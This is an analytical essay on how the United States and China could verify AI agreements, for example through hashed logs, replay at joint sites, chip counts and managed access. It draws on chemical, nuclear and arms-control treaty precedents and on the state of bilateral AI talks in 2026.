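Governments would have reasons to refuse these checks even if the checks fully protected every customer. An inspector who can tell whether an army uses a model may also learn what the army uses it for and on which computers. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off, in which states believe that the openness needed to show compliance makes them less secure. They consider it the central political problem for some AI agreements.

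### What each side would object to

American objections would start with the companies. A replay needs the weights of a commercial model, so the United States would have to let Chinese equipment work next to some of its firms' most valuable property. An international inspectorate would not be an easy way around this, because President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for super intelligence, is his administration's preferred name for AI.)

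The other American concern is classified use, and a dispute in 2026 suggests how strongly the US Defense Department would feel about it. The department wanted Anthropic to permit any lawful use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. When Anthropic sued, government lawyers argued that the company might disable or alter the model during a military operation. An Anthropic executive replied in a court declaration that the company could not log into the military's systems, had no remote off switch, and could not see what military users typed.

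If that is correct, the company's own logs would omit the customer that matters most to a claim about military targets. OpenAI described different terms for its agreement with the department, under which the models run only in the cloud, behind OpenAI's safety filters, and cleared OpenAI staff stay involved. How much a vendor sees of government use therefore depends on the contract. But the department regarded an American supplier's possible control over a model as a security risk, so it is unlikely to let a Chinese verifier's device near the same computers.

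China would object to relying on American technology. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips, and claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no technical evidence with the summons.

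US policy gave China some reason for suspicion. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that agencies explore such features. Nvidia later announced location software that data centre operators could choose to install. American officials want location checks to catch smugglers, but attestation needs much the same components: a factory key, a manufacturer's certificate and software that reports to someone else. A government that fears location tracking will therefore probably fear workload certificates too.

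Chinese chips would reverse the problem, because they would sign their reports with Chinese keys and Washington would have to trust their manufacturer. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tried to build its own supply.

A rival could also use customer records for purposes outside the agreement. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued rules to restrict remote access to advanced chips, closing part of a gap in export law. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rules. If a Chinese operator honestly declared which foreign data centres it rented, US officials could use the declaration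 to cut off its access. An agreement could forbid this, but China could not confirm that American export officials had never seen the list.

Both powers would be watching the countries that host those data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the November rules require licences for shipping the chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempt companies based in the United States. If a Malaysian data centre had American chips and Chinese tenants, the United States would want to count the chips and know who the tenants were, and China would want to know what the United States had seen. Malaysia's own ministries and banks might use the same building, but Malaysia would have no say in a treaty between the United States and China.

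Governments can use even talks about AI risks to gather intelligence. Former US officials told the South China Morning Post that AI safety talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Washington therefore has a good reason to attend, but Beijing has an equally good reason to say little.

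### How earlier treaties kept secrets from inspectors

Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to open military sites to inspectors without exposing everything else on them. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". By 1991 it had withdrawn the idea, partly because its own agencies disliked the thought of such visits, and supported managed access, which Britain had tried out in practice inspections at its own defence sites. In a challenge inspection, managed access works roughly as follows:

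1. The inspectors give at least 12 hours' notice before they arrive in the country, and then watch the exits of the site.
2. The two sides negotiate what the inspectors will see. The host has to provide access inside the perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival.
3. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit the analysis of samples to whether particular chemicals are present.
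4. It may ask the inspectors to pick a number of rooms at random in place of seeing them all.
5. If it keeps something closed, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the closed part has nothing to do with the suspicion.

Much of this would transfer to data centres. An operator could cover the labels on its servers, let inspectors choose halls at random, and release only a yes or no from each test. However, a finished computation leaves nothing on the chip to sample, unlike chemical weapons, which leave residues. Managed access could work for visits that count chips or check seals, but inspectors would still need earlier commitments to learn what the chips had done.

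The US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and the Senate insisted that no samples leave the country for analysis. A similar ban on removing log entries or model weights would fit well with replaying logged inferences on site. A presidential right to refuse inspections would be much more damaging, since presidents would probably use it for classified clusters.

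The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) starts from what a state declares. According to Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, the agency compares the state's reports about once a year with inspection results and other material, such as news, scientific papers and tips from other governments. An operator that wants to deceive the agency has to make all three sources agree. The state's reports stay confidential, which makes it easier for companies to supply an itemised inventory.

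States accepted nuclear inspections in stages, and the largest change followed a failure. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had pursued a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. The International Atomic Energy Agency then developed the Additional Protocol of 1997, which lets inspectors visit undeclared buildings at short notice, with managed access to protect commercial secrets. The regime remains unequal, because most member states accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to offer. Countries that host foreign data centres would probably see a similar inequality in checks on AI deployments.

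The US-Soviet arms treaties relied more on equal exposure. During a test flight, a missile radios engineering data, called telemetry, to its makers. The 1979 SALT II treaty allowed each side to encrypt this data unless doing so impeded verification, and the two governments argued over what that meant. START, signed in 1991, banned most encryption and required each side to give the other recordings of its test flights, along with the information needed to interpret them. Its successor, New START, reduced the exchange to at most five launches a year and let the launching side choose which ones.

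AI operators could make a similar exchange, with each side fully explaining the same number of training runs or days of serving. But a sample that the owner selects is almost useless for catching cheating, though it helps build familiarity. The original exchange also suited two countries with comparable missiles. If one country's AI developers are well ahead, the other country would gain more from a fully explained training run than it gives in return.

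Warhead inspections are the closest precedent for checking a model without seeing its weights. Radiation measurements can confirm that an object contains plutonium, but they also reveal how it was built. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a solution called an information barrier. Detectors would send their readings to a sealed computer, which would test whether the object contained weapons-grade plutonium above an agreed mass. The inspectors would see only a green or red light.

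In warhead inspections, neither side could fully trust a computer built by the other. Inspectors could not rule out a hidden switch that made the host's computer show a false pass, and the host could not rule out a hidden memory in the inspectors' computer that recorded the warhead's design. Russian scientists demonstrated a prototype in 2009, and British and Norwegian teams jointly designed a simpler device. In 2019 Princeton researchers built one around the 6502, a processor from 1975, partly because its age and simplicity made tampering less likely. The 6502 has about 3,500 transistors, compared with 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. No treaty has used any of these devices.

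Alexander Glaser, one of the Princeton researchers, had already proposed with two colleagues in 2014 to keep the secret out of the electronics altogether. The host would preload detectors with the inverse of the pattern a genuine warhead produces, so that a genuine one would give a flat, uninformative result. Cankaya's replay site is similar in that neither side has to trust the other's computers.

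### Comparing the methods

The table rates each method by what it exposes, whether both countries could accept it on equal terms, who holds the keys or records, and how close it is to practical use. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence in the earlier sections.

| Method | What the other side sees | Equal terms? | Who holds the keys or records | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary summaries | Totals the operator selects | Yes | Operator | Companies already publish them |
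| Customer records | Names, owners, payments | Weak, because export officials could misuse them | Cloud provider and developer | Companies collect them; no exchange between rivals |
| Power meters | When and where training runs | Yes, if both admit the meters | Verifier owns the meter, prover the building | One-chip experiments; simulated for whole sites |
| Hashed logs | Number of requests over time | Yes | Operator keeps the text, verifier the hashes | Mature method, untried between states |
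| Zero-knowledge proofs | The proof, and perhaps clues from its timing | Yes | Operator keeps the weights; no shared key | Prototypes with tight limits |
| Attestation | Software versions and chip identities | No, one country's firms may certify the other's chips | Chip maker | On sale for privacy; stolen keys defeat it |
| Hashing gateway | Hashes of all traffic | Yes | Each side builds some parts | Software simulation |
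| Replay at a joint site | Pass or fail | Yes, if each country hosts a site | Each side keeps its own computers | Replay tested; the site is a draft |
| Chip counts and site visits | Size and place of data centres | Yes on paper, but the larger country exposes more | Both sides keep inventories | Long practice with weapons, none with AI |
| Reading requests for purpose | Verdicts on conversations, or the text if people review them | Unlikely between rivals | Operator or joint site | Companies use it on their own customers |

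The most developed methods were built for customers who trust a supplier, and they leave the keys or records with companies that one of the two governments controls. Most methods that would suit both governments better need new devices or new sites. Hashed logs are the main exception. They reveal little and require no foreign chip, so the two governments could start exchanging hashes long before they agreed on who would be allowed to open an entry.

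### What exempting military clusters would do

Exempting the computers of both defence ministries would help reassure them, but whatever ran on those computers would go unchecked. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. Washington wanted about seven a year and Moscow offered no more than three. The two countries went on to carry out more than 1,000 tests underground.

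If the state in the invented example exempts 10,000 military chips, the operator's five lines can all remain true. The army would stop being a customer and select its targets with its own copy of the model on the exempt chips. The declaration would still show that a civilian service stayed civilian, which might matter to a hospital abroad, but the rival government would learn almost nothing from it about how the army used AI.

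Exemptions do less harm to limits on training if the parties cap the number of exempt chips. At the speeds assumed earlier, 10,000 chips would pass the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 29 days, while 2,000 chips would need about 145 days. Those 2,000 chips could still answer 144 million requests a day, about 1,400 times as many as the army office in the example sends. A cap can therefore slow a secret training run but cannot keep the army from using a model.

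A defence ministry could also declare the number of its AI chips and let inspectors count them under managed access, while keeping every workload secret. This would resemble IAEA safeguards, under which a state may withdraw nuclear material for military uses other than explosives, such as submarine reactors, but must keep the agency informed of the total quantity. Without a count, the operator could move chips into the exempt site whenever it wanted to avoid accounting for them at its declared sites. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would also reduce the number of bases that inspectors need to enter.

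### From summaries to replay on site

No government has published a plan for introducing these checks in stages. The sequence below combines proposals from the literature with the experience of earlier treaties.

1. **Summaries.** Each side reports its large clusters, the share of computing that serves customers, and serious incidents. The IAEA has a voluntary scheme through which states can send extra information monthly or quarterly, and Krawec suggests that AI developers do something similar. Researchers could meanwhile build a public database of AI news, patents and chip shipments without asking any state's permission.
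2. **Hashes.** Operators send the roots of their logs to the other side or to a neutral party. Nobody opens an entry yet, but the operators can no longer rewrite the past.
3. **Calibration.** Each side runs an agreed workload in the other's data centre and records the power readings and the normal differences between replays.
4. **Meters and visits.** Inspectors install meters in some declared halls and count chips under managed access.
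5. **Replay.** Both sides bring computers to a joint site, first to replay requests to an open model and later to replay entries from real logs.

Krawec rates the feasibility of the database as high, of voluntary reporting as moderate, and of compulsory hardware inventories as low, because inventories would need an international body with the power to demand them. Two states could instead agree to inventories in their own treaty. Operators should start hashing logs early, because a log they committed to in the first year is still useful evidence in the fifth if they have kept the text.

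The calibration step has a good precedent in the verification of a 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States estimated the size of Soviet tests from their seismic waves. The rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan weakens those waves less than the rock in Nevada does, so Soviet explosions looked larger than they were, and the Reagan administration accused Moscow of likely violations. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site with its own instruments near the blast. Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990. Replay thresholds have a similar weakness, since an honest operator using unfamiliar chips or software can appear to be cheating until someone measures how much they change the results.

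The sequence could stop after the summaries, which would let governments point to a verification process while exchanging nothing that the other side could test. The parties could reduce this risk by setting dates in the first agreement for the later steps. Those dates would not help much if the devices didn't work by then, so funding for the devices would have to come earlier.

### When a finding is ambiguous

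At the earlier rates of 3,000 replays a day and one damaged entry in 100,000, an honest operator would fail about 0.9 replays a month on average, while an operator that falsified one entry in 10,000 would fail about ten. The verifier has to decide how many failures justify a formal inquiry. The last column of the table assumes that the verifier began the month believing there was a 5% chance that the operator was falsifying entries at that rate.

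| Failures in a month that start an inquiry | How often an honest operator would reach this number | Chance of cheating, given that many failures or more |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Once in 15 months | 45% |
| 4 | Once in 6 years | 79% |
| 5 | Once in 33 years | 95% |

A threshold of five looks best if faults occur at random, but one bad batch of disks could damage hundreds of entries in an afternoon. To test for this, investigators could open more entries from the same machine and hour, and others from the same account. Disk damage would be concentrated on particular machines, while an operator hiding a customer would tend to falsify one account's entries across many machines. The verifier would also have to consider that its own replay computers might be faulty, and the operator would suspect the verifier of rigging them.

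A government's explanation for one suspicious finding can also be true without clearing it of other violations. In 2003 IAEA inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium in Iran, which had declared no such material. Iran blamed imported, second-hand centrifuge parts. By 2005 the agency had compared the traces with parts from Pakistan and found that they largely supported Iran's explanation, but it had established by other means that Iran had hidden a centrifuge programme for 18 years. Checking the explanation took evidence from a third country, and resolving a finding about a front company or a rented data centre probably would too.

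The graduated response that Baker and colleagues propose begins with a request for clarification, so the parties need a channel for such requests. START had a joint commission in which officials raised such matters in private. Confidentiality helps when the cause is embarrassing but innocent, such as a faulty serving program that drops log entries. A deadline for replies matters as much, because an operator that may delay its answer indefinitely can leave an ambiguous finding unresolved.

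### Where the diplomacy stands

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start new talks on AI safety. According to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first dialogue in the United States in September, and the two sides agreed to create a channel for reporting major AI incidents. The White House said the next meeting would take place by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

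In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the talks to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Officials set the next round for 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) described it as due that month, but it is unclear whether it took place as planned.

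The agenda that Chinese sources outlined before the November US-China AI dialogue did not include verification. Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists three expected topics: a shared scale for grading AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a place for AI in the wider relationship, with more countries taking part. The incident rules come closest to verification, since they would settle which events a government has to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it fails to report. Setting consequences for not reporting would soon raise the question of how the other side could learn of an unreported incident.

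Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump announced afterwards that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, but VOA notes that no written statement included this. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has defined a major military action or explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

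This promise is of the kind that is hardest to verify. Harack and colleagues rate rules for computing in data centres as impossible to verify today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. They rate rules for AI-enabled weapons as verifiable to a very limited degree today and to a limited degree after the same five years. Part of the reason is political, since a state would have to show a rival how its weapons work.

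Engineers are moving somewhat faster than diplomats. On 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm. Amodo is building a pilot that uses network taps to copy traffic from a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and checks the answers with DiFR, a replay score by Karvonen and colleagues. It is also working on packet hashing, power analysis and ways to wipe a machine's memory. The firm stands to gain from more funding, so its confidence that verification is possible carries less weight than results from the pilot would.

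Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a testbed of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, which attacks the system to find its weaknesses, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This independence was missing from most of the laboratory studies, in which the same researchers designed both the detector and the disguises meant to fool it. A serious test between states would also need a red team from each side, with months to prepare.

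Nuclear verification received public money well before the treaties that depended on it. In 1959, four years before the ban on atmospheric tests, the US research agency ARPA began Project Vela to detect nuclear explosions. Part of the money paid for a worldwide network of seismometers. Amodo names Vela and the 1988 joint experiment as models. In that experiment, US and Soviet scientists worked at each other's test sites, but Amodo mentions no Chinese participants in its own pilot or Lucid's testbed.
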